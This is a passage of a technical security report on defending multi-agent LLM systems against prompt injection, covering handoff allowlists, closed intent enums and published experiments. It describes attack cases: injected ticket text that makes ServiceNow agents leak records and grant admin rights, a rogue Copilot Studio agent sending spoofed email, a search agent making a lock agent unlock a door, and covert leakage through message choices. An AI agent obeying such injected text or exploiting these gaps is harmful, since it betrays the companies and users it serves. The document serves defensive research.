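Suppose a gatekeeper can search a knowledge base, and an automation agent can search it and run code. If the gatekeeper hands a task to the automation agent, the automation agent can search but not run code. This restriction is now the toolkit's default. Previously, the receiving agent kept all its tools, and developers can restore that behavior with a "passthrough" setting.

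This directly addresses the confused deputy problem. The gatekeeper gains nothing by manipulating the automation agent, because the automation agent can't do anything the gatekeeper couldn't do itself. The protection also doesn't depend on *q*. Even if every malicious text succeeded in manipulating every model, the automation agent would have no powers beyond the gatekeeper's to misuse.

But developers often create specialist agents so that other agents don't need their tools. The office's coordinator, for example, has no tool for queuing payments. Under PraisonAI's rule, the payments agent would lose its payment tool whenever the coordinator called on it, and the office couldn't pay anyone.

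For such cases, PraisonAI advises giving the sender the missing tool instead of switching to passthrough. In the office, the coordinator would get the payment tool. A compromised coordinator could then queue payments itself, without having to manipulate the payments agent, which is worse than the problem the rule was meant to solve. If tools lost in one handoff also stay lost in the next, the reader, which opens strangers' email, would need the payment tool too, because the job starts with the reader.

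So the rule suits handoffs where the receiver brings different instructions or a better model, but no additional powers. For a handoff like the coordinator's to payments, it is safer to use passthrough with a short list of targets and intents, and have the payment program check each invoice.

PraisonAI's first code example is also confusing. The sending agent has no tools, so the receiver should keep none, but according to a comment in the code, the receiver gets the search tool. Developers whose coordinators have no tools should test which tools the receiver keeps. PraisonAI recommends testing that a receiver can't use tools the sender lacks.

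### What products allow when no list is written

Most toolkits let developers write per-source lists, but they differ in what happens when a developer doesn't write one. The table below includes the *Handoff rules* in Google Cloud's agent builder and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as described by The Prompt Shelf, a third-party reference.

| Product | How a developer restricts targets | If the developer writes no restriction |
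|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework for .NET | Declares one-way links between agents | No handoffs |
| Microsoft Agent Framework for Python | Declares one-way links between agents | Every agent can hand off to every other |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Gives each agent a `handoffs` list | No handoffs |
| Google Cloud | Arranges agents as parents and children, then adds conditions | Instructions guide transfers between parent and child |
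| Claude Code | Names the permitted agents in an `Agent(...)` entry among the tools | A plain `Agent` entry permits any agent |
| Claude Managed Agents | Gives each agent a list of saved agents | No saved agents, but an agent can define new ones |

If a developer adds the office's six agents to Microsoft's framework and forgets to declare any links, the .NET version allows no handoffs and the Python version allows all 30. The mistake shows up in .NET the first time someone tries to pay an invoice, but it may never show up in Python, because all the legitimate handoffs work. Python's default also means that declaring a single link removes almost all the others, and deleting the last declared link brings them all back.

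The first workflow in Microsoft's training unit uses this default. It has three financial analysts, which cover company filings, international risk and credit. Their instructions tell the filings and credit analysts to hand certain cases to the risk analyst. But the code declares no links, so the framework allows all six possible handoffs, and only the instructions discourage the other four. Microsoft later shows how to declare the links and explains that this prevents unexpected handoffs.

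Google's feature differs from a fixed list because its rules can force a transfer between a parent and a child agent when a condition is true, or block the transfer until then. Google Cloud gives the example of sending users to different agents depending on whether they have logged in, and contrasts this with written instructions, which the model might not follow. OpenAI's toolkit can do something similar by using a function to turn a handoff on or off while the system runs.

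In the office, a condition of this kind could enable the arrow from the coordinator to payments only after a person had approved the invoice. Until then, the reader's reachable set would contain three agents instead of five. But the condition has to depend on something the agents can't change. If the coordinator could set the variable that records the approval, an attacker who controlled the coordinator could enable the arrow too.

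If a developer gives a Claude Code agent a list of tools that doesn't include `Agent`, the agent can't start other agents. But if the developer leaves out the whole list, the agent inherits every tool available to agents of its kind. *Agents*, another third-party guide, adds that the list of permitted agents applies only when the user starts a session as that particular agent, and has no effect on agents that the ordinary main conversation starts. Claude Code also registers several built-in agents by default in interactive sessions, including a general-purpose one with all the tools available to such agents. A developer can exclude a particular built-in agent by adding it to a list of denied permissions, but anything not on that list stays available.

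In Claude Managed Agents, the lists of saved agents are empty by default and can each hold up to 20 agents. But the newest configuration type also lets an agent define "inline" agents while it works, and this setting is on by default. An agent can also write programs, called dynamic workflows, that run many agents in the background. A developer who lists two permitted agents and changes nothing else has therefore not limited delegation to those two. To do that, the developer has to switch off inline agents for ordinary delegation, and either switch them off for workflows too or disable workflows.

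An inline agent is less dangerous than an unlisted saved agent because it has the same tools as the agent that the session runs. As with PraisonAI's rule, the result is more workers but no new tools. Still, a compromised agent could use inline agents to multiply itself, and nobody has reviewed the instructions it gives them.

Mistakes seem most likely when developers upgrade from the older "coordinator" type, which let an agent delegate only to the agents on its list. If a developer copies that list to the new type but leaves out the new settings, inline agents and workflows are both enabled, as Anthropic's migration instructions clearly explain. The same list then no longer covers everything the agent can delegate to.

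### Two products whose agents could find each other by default

In 2025, security researchers published reports on two widely used business products whose agents could use one another by default. Both reports describe demonstrations by companies that sell monitoring for such products, and neither documents an attack on a real customer.

The AppOmni finding mentioned earlier comes from a report on ServiceNow's Now Assist. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found that agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and became "discoverable" by each other. When one agent couldn't finish a task, the platform searched the team for one that could.

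Costello created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. The user put malicious text in a ticket. After an administrator asked an agent to categorize it, the contents of a ticket the user had no right to see appeared in the user's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user administrator rights and emailed the contents of records to an address outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

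The agents had these powers because, by default, they act with the privileges of whoever started the task. The administrator started it, so the agents had the administrator's privileges, even though the decisive text came from someone with almost none. Restricting who could use the agents didn't help either. In Costello's main test, only the administrator had access to them.

ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended (The Hacker News, 2025) and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also describes the defaults as intentional design choices. The flaw in that headline is a separate one, which ServiceNow has fixed. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists Costello's finding as risk research rather than an incident, which seems right.

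Costello recommends that a person approve sensitive actions, and that companies split their agents into teams that each contain only the agents needed for one task. A team of *k* agents has *k*(*k* − 1) arrows, because each agent can call every other. The invoice office as a single team would have all 30 arrows. Moving payments and mail into a separate team would leave 14 arrows and reduce the reader's reachable set to three agents.

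But the coordinator would then lose access to payments too. If each agent belongs to one team, the coordinator can't use the payments agent unless the reader can as well. Teams work well for separating unrelated jobs, but within a single job they have the same weakness as a global list. Costello himself says that splitting agents up reduces the possible harm without removing it.

The other report, Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, concerns a feature that Microsoft announced in 2025 for Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. It lets one agent use another's knowledge and tools, so a company has to build its email-sending agent only once. The feature was on by default for new agents. Zenity built a customer support agent that could send email from a company's official address, then connected a second, malicious agent to it, which sent emails that appeared to come from the company.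 Nothing appeared in the support agent's activity log, and Copilot Studio gave its owner no way to see which other agents had connected to it.

According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, a person who connects one agent to another must own the second agent or have had it shared with them, and both agents must be in the same environment. To use an agent with this feature switched on, a stranger would first need an insider's access, or would need an insider to connect it to an agent that the public can use. Zenity advises companies to assume that anyone on the internet can use such an agent anonymously, which is sensible as a worst case but overstates the default. Its own scenarios include a guest account and an employee who is about to leave.

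Neither Zenity nor *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) reports a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft does document that any agent can connect to another in the same environment unless the owner turns the option off. Makers can also stop the conversation history from going to the connected agent, so that agent receives only the task.

In the Copilot Studio case, unlike in the invoice office, the attacker built a new agent and chose its targets instead of compromising an existing agent. A per-source list would not have helped if the person who built the agent could also write its list. In the office, one developer writes the lists for all six agents, and a new agent can't send anything until that developer adds a rule for it. A company whose employees build their own agents similarly needs the receiving agent's owner or an administrator to approve each new sender.

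## How far does a closed intent enum limit what can be asked?

A target allowlist leaves each permitted route open to any message. The invoice office has to let the coordinator contact the payments agent, so with only an allowlist in place, an attacker who controls the coordinator can send that agent any text. A closed intent enum limits the messages by making the coordinator choose from a fixed list of requests instead of writing its own text. The coordinator sends only the name `queue_payment` and an invoice number, and the router inserts the number into the developer's template.

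The attacker's wording therefore can't reach the payments model, as long as the handoff's arguments can't contain a sentence and no other text arrives with it. In the formula from the previous section, *q* for this handoff falls to zero, however susceptible the model is to injected instructions. The payments agent stays in the reader's reachable set, and the attacker can still misdirect it by influencing which payments it queues. But the attacker can't compromise it by giving it a new task or getting it to misuse its access to the mail agent.

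### Counting the possible messages

A message chosen from *K* possible messages can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits of information. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) derives this bound for agents that communicate through a fixed interface. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a program that sits between a model and the software the model calls, and either passes on a permitted value or refuses. A developer can find *K* by counting the permitted values, without knowing how the model behaves.

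The `event` field in Anthropic's script holds up to 2,000 characters. The basic English character set has 95 printable characters, including the space, so a full field can carry

2,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 95 ≈ 13,140 bits,

and more if the attacker uses other alphabets. Now suppose that the office's payments agent accepts two intents, `queue_payment` and a new one called `hold_payment`, and that 200 invoices are open. The coordinator can choose from 2 × 200 = 400 messages, which carry at most

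log<sub>2</sub> 400 ≈ 8.6 bits.

A single bit can decide whether a company pays a large invoice, so counting bits doesn't measure the possible harm. A closed enum helps because a developer can review all 400 messages. Each either queues or holds the payment of one open invoice, and the developer can work out what would happen if an attacker chose it. Nobody could do that for every possible text of 2,000 characters.

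The limit also applies to each message separately. A compromised coordinator could spell out a secret through the order in which it names invoices, and a 128-bit encryption key would take 15 messages. The attacker would need some way to observe the choices, for example by seeing which invoices the company pays. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* cautions that a small set of outputs does not prevent such leaks by itself, and gives a tighter bound for cases where the task almost always determines the right message. If the actual message differs from the right one with probability *ε*, it can reveal at most

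*h*(*ε*) + *ε* log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1) bits

about anything else the agent knows, where *h*(*ε*) = −*ε* log<sub>2</sub> *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *ε*). For 400 messages and an *ε* of 1%, this is about 0.17 bits per message instead of 8.6. A simpler way for the office to reduce the leak is to tie each coordinator session to one invoice, as described earlier. The coordinator can then choose only between queuing and holding, which is one bit.

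An attacker who controls the coordinator can't name a bank account, because neither intent has a field for one, but can submit an invoice and have the coordinator apply `queue_payment` to it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case, in which a model reads files one at a time and answers only whether each contains an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into answering yes, but the attacker gains nothing, because a real invoice would have got the same answer. In the office, the attacker does gain something, because a compromised coordinator can request payment for a bogus invoice that would normally fail the comparison with the ledger. The payment program's own check of the invoice then has to stop the payment.

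### Which arguments can carry a sentence

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends structured outputs between the steps of a workflow, such as "enums, fixed schemas, required field names", to eliminate the freeform channels attackers use to smuggle instructions. It later says that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it. The later statement is more accurate because, although an enum eliminates free text, a schema can still allow it in a required field such as `reason`.

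A closed set of actions can still leave room for free text. Gwen Davis of GitHub gives an example in which an agent handling a software issue must choose one of four actions: ask for more information, assign the issue to someone, close it as a duplicate or do nothing. Anything else fails validation. But the request for more information includes a list of strings describing what is missing, and those strings can contain anything. The name of the person assigned is also an open string, although a team could easily list its members. Only the number of the duplicated issue can't hold a sentence. The example works well enough for Davis's goal, which is to stop agents from misunderstanding one another, but an attacker could still pass arbitrary text through the missing-information field.

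The table below compares kinds of argument by the most information one value can carry. The last three rows are fields from Anthropic's finance templates.

| Argument | Maximum bits | What an attacker could put there |
|---|---|---|
| One of 200 open invoices | 7.6 | An existing invoice number |
| An amount from €0.01 to €10,000.00 | 19.9 | Any amount in the range |
| `INV-` and six digits | 19.9 | Any invoice number, real or not |
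| `account`: 64 characters, no spaces | 387 | About ten words joined by hyphens |
| `context_ref`: 256 characters, spaces allowed | 1,564 | About 40 ordinary words |
| `event`: 2,000 characters, if limited to the 95 basic English ones | 13,140 | About 300 ordinary words |

The tightest restriction on an identifier is a live list, which the router reads from the company's records when a handoff arrives. If the office has no open invoice numbered `INV-999999`, the router rejects it, whereas a six-digit pattern would accept it. However, no developer has reviewed the contents of a live list. If the office listed suppliers by name, someone could register a supplier whose name reads as an instruction, and the router would deliver it as a valid value. The list should therefore contain only identifiers that the company generates itself.

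Numbers need an upper limit. An ordinary amount is too short to carry an instruction, but a 2,000-digit number can hold about 6,640 bits, enough for a long message. A model might never decode it, but restricting the range rules out such a message and also caps the amount an attacker can enter.

Other arguments can't be narrowed this way without becoming useless. The intent `propose_change` must accept a supplier's new bank account number, and an attacker's account number fits the same format. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents that keep information between tasks, makes the general point that an attacker can do harm this way without any malicious instruction. The agent performs the steps its user intended, but with the attacker's account as the destination. Restricting an argument's type prevents injection through it but doesn't ensure that its value is correct.

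Software can apply the ordering in the table automatically. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels each value with its source and type, and ranks types by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false values below enums and enums below strings. A policy can then let a true-or-false value from an untrusted document influence an important action while blocking a string from the same document, because the true-or-false value carries at most one bit. Whether one bit is safe depends on the question it answers. For example, letting the document determine whether the company should pay is much riskier than letting it determine whether it "contains an invoice".

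### Two patterns that let words through

Many developers settle for a pattern that limits which characters a string may contain. The finance templates use two such patterns, which *Design Patterns &amp; Notable Decisions* reprints:

```
context_ref and evidence_refs:   ^[A-Za-z0-9 ._/:#-]+$
account:                         ^[A-Za-z0-9._:-]+$
```

The square brackets contain the permitted characters. The pattern for `context_ref` permits letters, digits, six punctuation marks and the space. The following text passes:

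```
The supplier moved offices in March. See page 4 of the letter.
```

An attacker can't use commas, apostrophes, question marks or parentheses, but can still write clear English sentences without them, and 256 characters is enough for several. Such text does no harm in `context_ref`, because the script never delivers that field. But the ledger reconciler's main agent receives `evidence_refs`, a list that can hold several such entries unless the schema also limits their number.

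The pattern for `account` forbids spaces, which stops an ordinary sentence. It permits hyphens, however, so this passes:

```
the-supplier-moved-offices-in-march-see-page-4
```

People and language models can both read that easily, so the `account` field is a weaker barrier than its ban on spaces suggests. It is still unknown how often a model would obey an instruction written this way in a field where it expects an account code. The odd format and the 64-character limit probably make an attack less reliable, but relying on the model's judgment to filter attacks loses the main advantage of checking in code.

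The template's README, *GL Reconciler*, states that a malicious payload in an outside document "cannot reach a shell, a write tool, or a firm system". The reader has no tools, but this only partly supports the claim, because text in `evidence_refs` can reach the main agent, which has read-only connections to the firm's ledgers and instructs the worker that writes files. The firm's remaining protections are the critic's checks and the requirement that a person outside the system approve any change to the ledger.

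A better filter would specify the format of a valid account code instead of excluding a few characters. If a firm's codes all consist of four digits, a hyphen and two digits, the pattern can require exactly that. A firm also has a complete list of its accounts, so the validator could reject any code that isn't on it.

### Three agents rebuilt with restricted types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents work when only restricted types pass between them. It starts from a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't choose actions, while a privileged model chooses the actions and never sees the text. The quarantined model can store text in an opaque variable, which the privileged model can pass on by name without reading it. This is enough to show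 a user the summary of an email, but not to choose an action that depends on what the email says.

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model return four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed set. The model could return several values at once, but they limited the length of lists because a long list of numbers could spell out a text. They built an ordinary and a protected version of each of three agents.

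The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, for one that matches a user's request. The attacker writes a product review containing an injection that steers the agent away from the right product. In the protected version, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on relevance and on how strongly it supports the product. The privileged agent sees only the number of reviews and the median scores.

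The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with an attacker who tries to obtain the user's private calendar entries. The protected version reduces the email thread to a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed slots, and keeps the meeting description in an opaque variable.

The bug-fixing agent works from reports that anyone can submit, and the injection makes it create an unwanted file. The quarantined model reduces the report to one of about 50 bug categories, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It gives each file as a number, which ordinary code converts back into a name. A planner without access to the report then writes three possible plans. A judge with access to the report picks the best plan but returns only its number, so the report can influence this choice by at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits.

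| Agent | Tasks completed: ordinary | Tasks completed: protected | Attacks succeeding: ordinary | Attacks succeeding: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (500 tasks) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (100 tasks) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (180 tasks) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents had no measurable losses, and their apparent gains were only three tasks in 500 and one in 100. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, although it used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the GPT-4o used in the other two. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. A user may need a paragraph to explain what the program should have done, and no category can replace that explanation. The researchers also set aside 52 bugs for development and needed considerable testing to settle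 on a schema for the categories.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because each experiment used one fixed injection text. The argument for security rests on the design, in which the privileged model receives no text from the attacker. That argument doesn't cover lies, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection. A malicious reviewer can still get a product scored 0 by injecting the quarantined model or writing a harsh review. Taking the median limits the effect of a few false reviews, but a seller who writes most of the reviews can set the score.

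The calendar design may also have a gap. After the two sides agree on a time, the agent copies the opaque description into the user's calendar. The privileged model never reads the description during that exchange, but it has access to the calendar and may read the description, including any text an attacker put there, when it schedules the next meeting. The experiment couldn't detect this because Jacob and colleagues tested each email thread by itself. In the invoice office, text that an attacker plants in a supplier's record could return the same way, so an opaque variable has to stay opaque wherever the system stores it.

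Referring to files by number would also fix the weakness in `evidence_refs`. The ledger reconciler could number the documents it receives, and the reader could return "document 3, page 2" as two whole numbers. If outsiders choose the file names, the main agent should see only the numbers, since a file name can contain a sentence too.

### Which jobs fit a fixed menu

The strictest version of a closed enum is the action-selector pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. A model translates a request into one or more actions from a predefined list and never sees the results. Their example is a customer service agent that can send a link to the customer's last order, or point them to the settings for changing a password or payment details. An injection hidden in the order data has no effect because the model never reads it. An injection in the customer's message can change which action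 the model picks, but can't add one to the list. Developers can also give the actions placeholders for the model to fill, which again raises the question of what the arguments may contain.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications and found this pattern applicable to two. One is an assistant that finds and organizes files on a computer. A fixed list of commands makes it immune to injections in the files, but it loses most of its usefulness. If a user asks for every PDF about taxes, the model can't read the text to tell which ones qualify. The other is a furniture shop's chatbot, which compares each message with a list of likely customer requests. It blocks any legitimate request that the developers didn't foresee.

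The paper proposes different designs for the other eight applications, which include assistants for screening job applicants, medical diagnosis and software engineering. For example, an unrestricted agent that answers questions from a database checks whether a query's result answers the question and, if not, writes another query. An action selector can't do this because it never receives the result. Giving it more actions to choose from wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't have information about what the previous action found.

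Some of that information can be returned safely if there are few possible answers. For sorting files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest running a separate model on each file and letting it return only true or false, or one of a fixed set of categories. A malicious file can then affect only how the assistant treats that file, which may still be put in the wrong place. The approach fails when the task can't be divided in advance or the useful answer is an explanation rather than a category.

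The invoice office falls between these cases. As a pure action selector, its coordinator would have to request payments without learning whether the ledger checker had found a match. It needs an answer from the checker, but that answer can be limited to `matches`, `differs` or `not_found`. The intent enum covers only handoffs, so the developer has to separately restrict the answers that the ledger checker and the supplier records agent return.

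### Intents that sort requests and intents that restrict agents

Chatbot-building software often calls a category of user request an "intent", which can make a system look more restricted than it is. In one commercial platform, a developer defines categories, such as billing, and describes what belongs in each. A model assigns the customer's message to a category, and rules then route the conversation to the right specialist agent. A rule can be an exact comparison, such as "the category equals billing", or a condition in ordinary language that a model interprets. By default, the specialist receives the full conversation.

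The closed set of categories determines only where the conversation goes. The customer's own words still reach the billing agent, including any injection that the classifier mistook for a billing question. An intent restricts the sender only if it replaces the message. A developer can check whether it does by looking at what the receiving model gets. In the invoice office, the model gets `queue_payment` and a number, whereas here it gets a label and everything the customer wrote.

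Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify a related weakness in one possible defense for the furniture chatbot, a classifier that blocks messages that aren't about furniture. The classifier makes one decision for the whole message, so an attacker can combine a furniture question with an unrelated request and get both through. Adding more categories wouldn't solve this, because any label that lets the original message through also lets through the unrelated request.

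Developers on the commercial platform can make its categories stricter by withholding the conversation history from the specialist and passing only selected variables. If those variables are numbers or fixed choices, the result is close to a closed enum. Another setting replaces the history with a summary, but a summary is still text, and a model that has read an injection may repeat it there.

This is harder to change in Microsoft's framework, which shares the full conversation with every agent. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* tells developers to design agents that rely on this history instead of summaries. Adding an enum to the handoff would therefore do little until the developer also worked out which facts each agent needs and removed the rest of the conversation.

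## What have experiments found?

The separate effects of target allowlists and closed intent enums appear to be unmeasured, because the closest published experiments test related restrictions or switch on several at once. An experiment to measure them would attack the same group of agents with no restrictions, with only a target allowlist, with only a closed intent enum, and with both, each time counting the attacks that succeeded and the legitimate jobs that failed. Some of the published experiments include comparisons that come close to this.

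### A permission check behind a compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of four components around a database of 1,000 email records. A supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order. A researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on the database. Only the researcher and validator use a language model, a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The supervisor and executor are ordinary programs. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 kinds of action, and ran the set three times with different random seeds.

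In the main attack, the team replaced the validator with a routine that forges an approval for every task. Without further protection, all the unsafe tasks ran. The team then gave the executor two checks of its own. The first requires a signed token, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that works once, for one task. The second looks up the proposed action in a policy listing which actions are permitted on which data. With both checks, no unsafe task ran, although the validator remained compromised in every trial. The checks blocked none of the safe tasks.

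To find out which check was responsible, Safin and colleagues tested each one alone, with only one seed, against an attacker who held the signing key. The policy stopped every attack. The token stopped none, because a signature proves only that someone with the key approved an action. The same limit applies to a router that identifies senders by their sessions. Tokens should help against an attacker without the key, but the team leaves that test for later work.

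The policy in these tests was copied from the labels used to score the results, so the 0% showed only that the executor obeyed the policy. The team then repeated the attack with a list of permitted actions and data written by hand without access to the labels, and again no unsafe task ran. But the same people wrote the tasks and the list, and the list agrees with the labels on all 60 tasks, so the attacker never attempted a harmful action that the list allowed. The three seeds add little evidence, because neither the forged approvals nor the policy depends on chance.

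This list is closer to resource authorization than to a target allowlist. The supervisor always passes work along in the same order, so the unprotected pipeline's routes were already as narrow as an allowlist could make them. The attack still succeeded every time, because the validator is supposed to send approved actions to the executor.

In another attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the validator, now a working model again, read the researcher's summary. The validator rejected every unsafe task even without the executor's checks, so this attack provides little evidence about the checks' value. But the forged approval also led the validator to reject safe tasks, 59% of them without the executor's checks and 49% with them. Safin and colleagues attribute this difference to variation in the validator's judgment.

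They then added an observer, another call to the same model, to delete claims of prior approval from the summary. The share of safe tasks rejected fell to 7%. The validator mistakenly approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, about three of 72 trials, and the executor stopped them. Those are the only trials in which the policy caught a real model's mistake. In all the others it stopped, a script was used in place of the validator.

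### What route checks add in MAS-Guard

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Oracle, comes closest to testing a target allowlist. It describes a system with two layers. The outer layer gives each agent a charter, a contract that states the agent's role, the message formats it accepts, the subjects it may discuss and the capabilities it may use. A separate configuration lists the routes between agents that are always allowed or always blocked, and sets what happens to a message on any other route. Code checks the routes, formats and capabilities, while a language model judges whether a message fits the charter's subjects. The inner layer uses model-based detectors to look for injected instructions and unintended tool calls inside each agent.

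The team tested MAS-Guard on six existing or reconstructed collections of attacks, four of them involving several agents. ACIArena spreads malicious instructions through groups of agents that write code or solve mathematics problems. AgentLeak tests whether agents reveal private data, and TAMAS includes agents that collude or impersonate others. OmniLeak, which the team had to rebuild because its code was unavailable, involves a database agent and an agent that sends email. For one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the researchers also switched on each group of checks by itself:

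| Checks switched on | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS | OmniLeak | All six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 23.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Routes, formats and capabilities | 22.3% | 22.8% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 26.4% |
| Subjects, judged by a model | 12.0% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 21.7% |
| Detectors inside each agent | 23.8% | 10.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| All of them | 11.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

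The percentages are attack success rates as each collection defines them. The checks in code, which include the route list, reduced the overall rate by less than one percentage point, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

The result is nearly the same without the two single-agent collections, even though a route list has little to restrict in them and they contain more than half of the 6,615 attacks. The average, weighted by number of attacks, is 14.0% over all six collections and 13.3% over the four multi-agent ones.

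A better explanation is how the team configured the routes. In ACIArena, MAS-Guard let messages through on unlisted routes because the toolkits can create agents and routes that the configuration doesn't anticipate, so it wasn't enforcing a target allowlist that refuses everything else. The TAMAS configuration blocked unlisted routes but permitted the agents to coordinate with one another and broadcast messages. In AgentLeak, the configuration listed all the intended routes, and private data can leak along those too. OmniLeak had the strictest list, which permitted nine of the 30 possible routes among six participants. But GPT-5.6 Terra almost never fell for the OmniLeak attacks even without protection, so the list had little to prevent.

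The ablation (an experiment that removes or isolates parts of a system) is therefore weak evidence about strict per-source lists. It supports Kachuee and colleagues' narrower conclusion that many attacks use permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so checks on those things can't stop them. The checks did stop some attacks. In one ACIArena case, the code blocked an outgoing message because it contained a web address, which the sender's charter prohibited.

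The subject checks were more effective between agents, cutting the ACIArena rate in half. For example, in one TAMAS case, an attacker posing as an education director expanded a request for one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The route, format and capability were all permitted, but the model judging the message recognized that the request went beyond the task. With these checks, the sender still writes free text that another model has to interpret, so they aren't a closed intent enum. An enum could have handled this case more reliably with an intent such as `make_quiz` and a student number fixed when the session began.

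Judging text can also block legitimate requests. In a harmless AgentLeak case, the subject checks blocked a document request that contained only authorized fields. The AgentLeak charters also contained unusually good information, because a program filled them in from each test case's statement of which data the agents could share. A company would have to write that statement itself.

MAS-Guard as a whole reduced attack success with all three models tested, from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse Glimmer 30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3. However, the attacks did not adapt to the charters, and the implementation has a weakness that an adaptive attacker might look for. If the checks on a message take longer than 45 seconds, MAS-Guard cancels them and lets the message through instead of refusing it by default.

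### Graphs of permitted messages

ControlValve, a defense that Jha and colleagues published in 2026, sounds closer to a target allowlist. Kachuee and colleagues describe it as based on permitted control-flow graphs, which map which steps may follow which. They don't include it among the eight defenses they compare with MAS-Guard, so their results don't show whether a stricter graph would have done better than their own route checks.

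A smaller study does isolate something like a graph of permitted messages. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, set up six agents that analyze financial documents and attacked them in 14 ways, with 50 malicious texts for each. One of their four defenses compares the agents' messages with a map of the expected ones and flags deviations. They tested it alone:

| Kind of attack | Without the map | With the map |
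|---|---|---|
| Through the user's input | 19% | 14% |
| Through the output of a tool | 43% | 38% |
| Through messages between agents | 31% | 24% |
| Through the coordinator's decisions | 28% | 4.5% |

The attacks on the coordinator try to send work to the wrong agent, corrupt the combined result or keep a compromised job running. Several of them change who contacts whom, or in what order, so a map can reveal them. The map has much less effect on attacks through messages between agents, because most of these change a message's content and don't need to change its route. One would expect this pattern from a target allowlist.

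Unlike a target allowlist, the detector also looks for unusual message volumes and contents, and it raises an alarm where a router would refuse delivery. The paper used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reports the highest success rate among them for each attack.

Some of the other results are also hard to explain. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages reduced attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because an injected instruction can't forge a signature. But a manipulated agent sends malicious messages as itself, so they should carry valid signatures, as the signed approvals did in the pipeline of Safin and colleagues. Paul and Nandy also give a success rate of 4.2% with all four defenses on, but their rates for the four kinds of attack average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks. The detector's results are best treated as a plausible illustration.

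Two further studies examine the shape of the graph. *BlindGuard* (2025) covers systems in which a central agent connects to all the others and the outer agents have no links among themselves. In one case, an attack from an outer agent reached the center but spread no further, partly because the outer agents weren't linked. A detector was also running and may have helped contain the attack. The paper still rates this shape as high risk overall, because a compromised center can send messages to every other agent. The invoice office is built around its coordinator, so it has the same strength and weakness.

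In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), attackers who first worked out which agents were connected succeeded much more often than those who spread malicious text without that information. They didn't start with a copy of the graph, so keeping the allowlists secret may delay an attack but not prevent it.

### Rules that follow information from agent to agent

SEAgent, a system from early 2026, checks the history of a request when an agent tries to act on it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each tool by what it affects, how sensitive it is and whether its output can be trusted, and they mark agents from unverified sources. While the system runs, SEAgent records which agents and tools have passed information to one another. A rule can then forbid a sensitive action if the information leading to it came from an unverified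 agent, however many trusted agents it passed through. This is mandatory access control, meaning the system imposes the rules and individual agents can't relax them.

In the case study most relevant to handoffs, a user installs a web search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to send the smart lock agent a request to unlock the front door. Without protection, the lock agent unlocks it. SEAgent lets the message through but blocks the unlocking because it can trace the request back to the unverified search agent. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem. A target allowlist could also have stopped the attack, and earlier, by refusing the message. But if the two agents had a legitimate reason to communicate, the allowlist would have to permit the route.

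Ji and colleagues used a case study because they found no large collection of attacks of this kind. Their larger tests involve single agents. On AgentDojo, a widely used collection of prompt-injection tests, SEAgent reduced attack success from 39% to 0%. On an extended version of InjecAgent, another collection, attack success without protection ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent reduced it to 0% for every type. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people then checked.

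SEAgent's rules are poorly suited to work that must turn outside information into consequential actions. One rule forbids moderately or highly sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered external information. If the invoice office labeled incoming email as unfiltered and payments as sensitive, this rule would block it from paying any emailed invoice. The office would have to write an exception for the path from the reader through the coordinator to payments, and a compromised reader could then use that exception. A closed intent enum would still help, because it limits what agents can send along that path.

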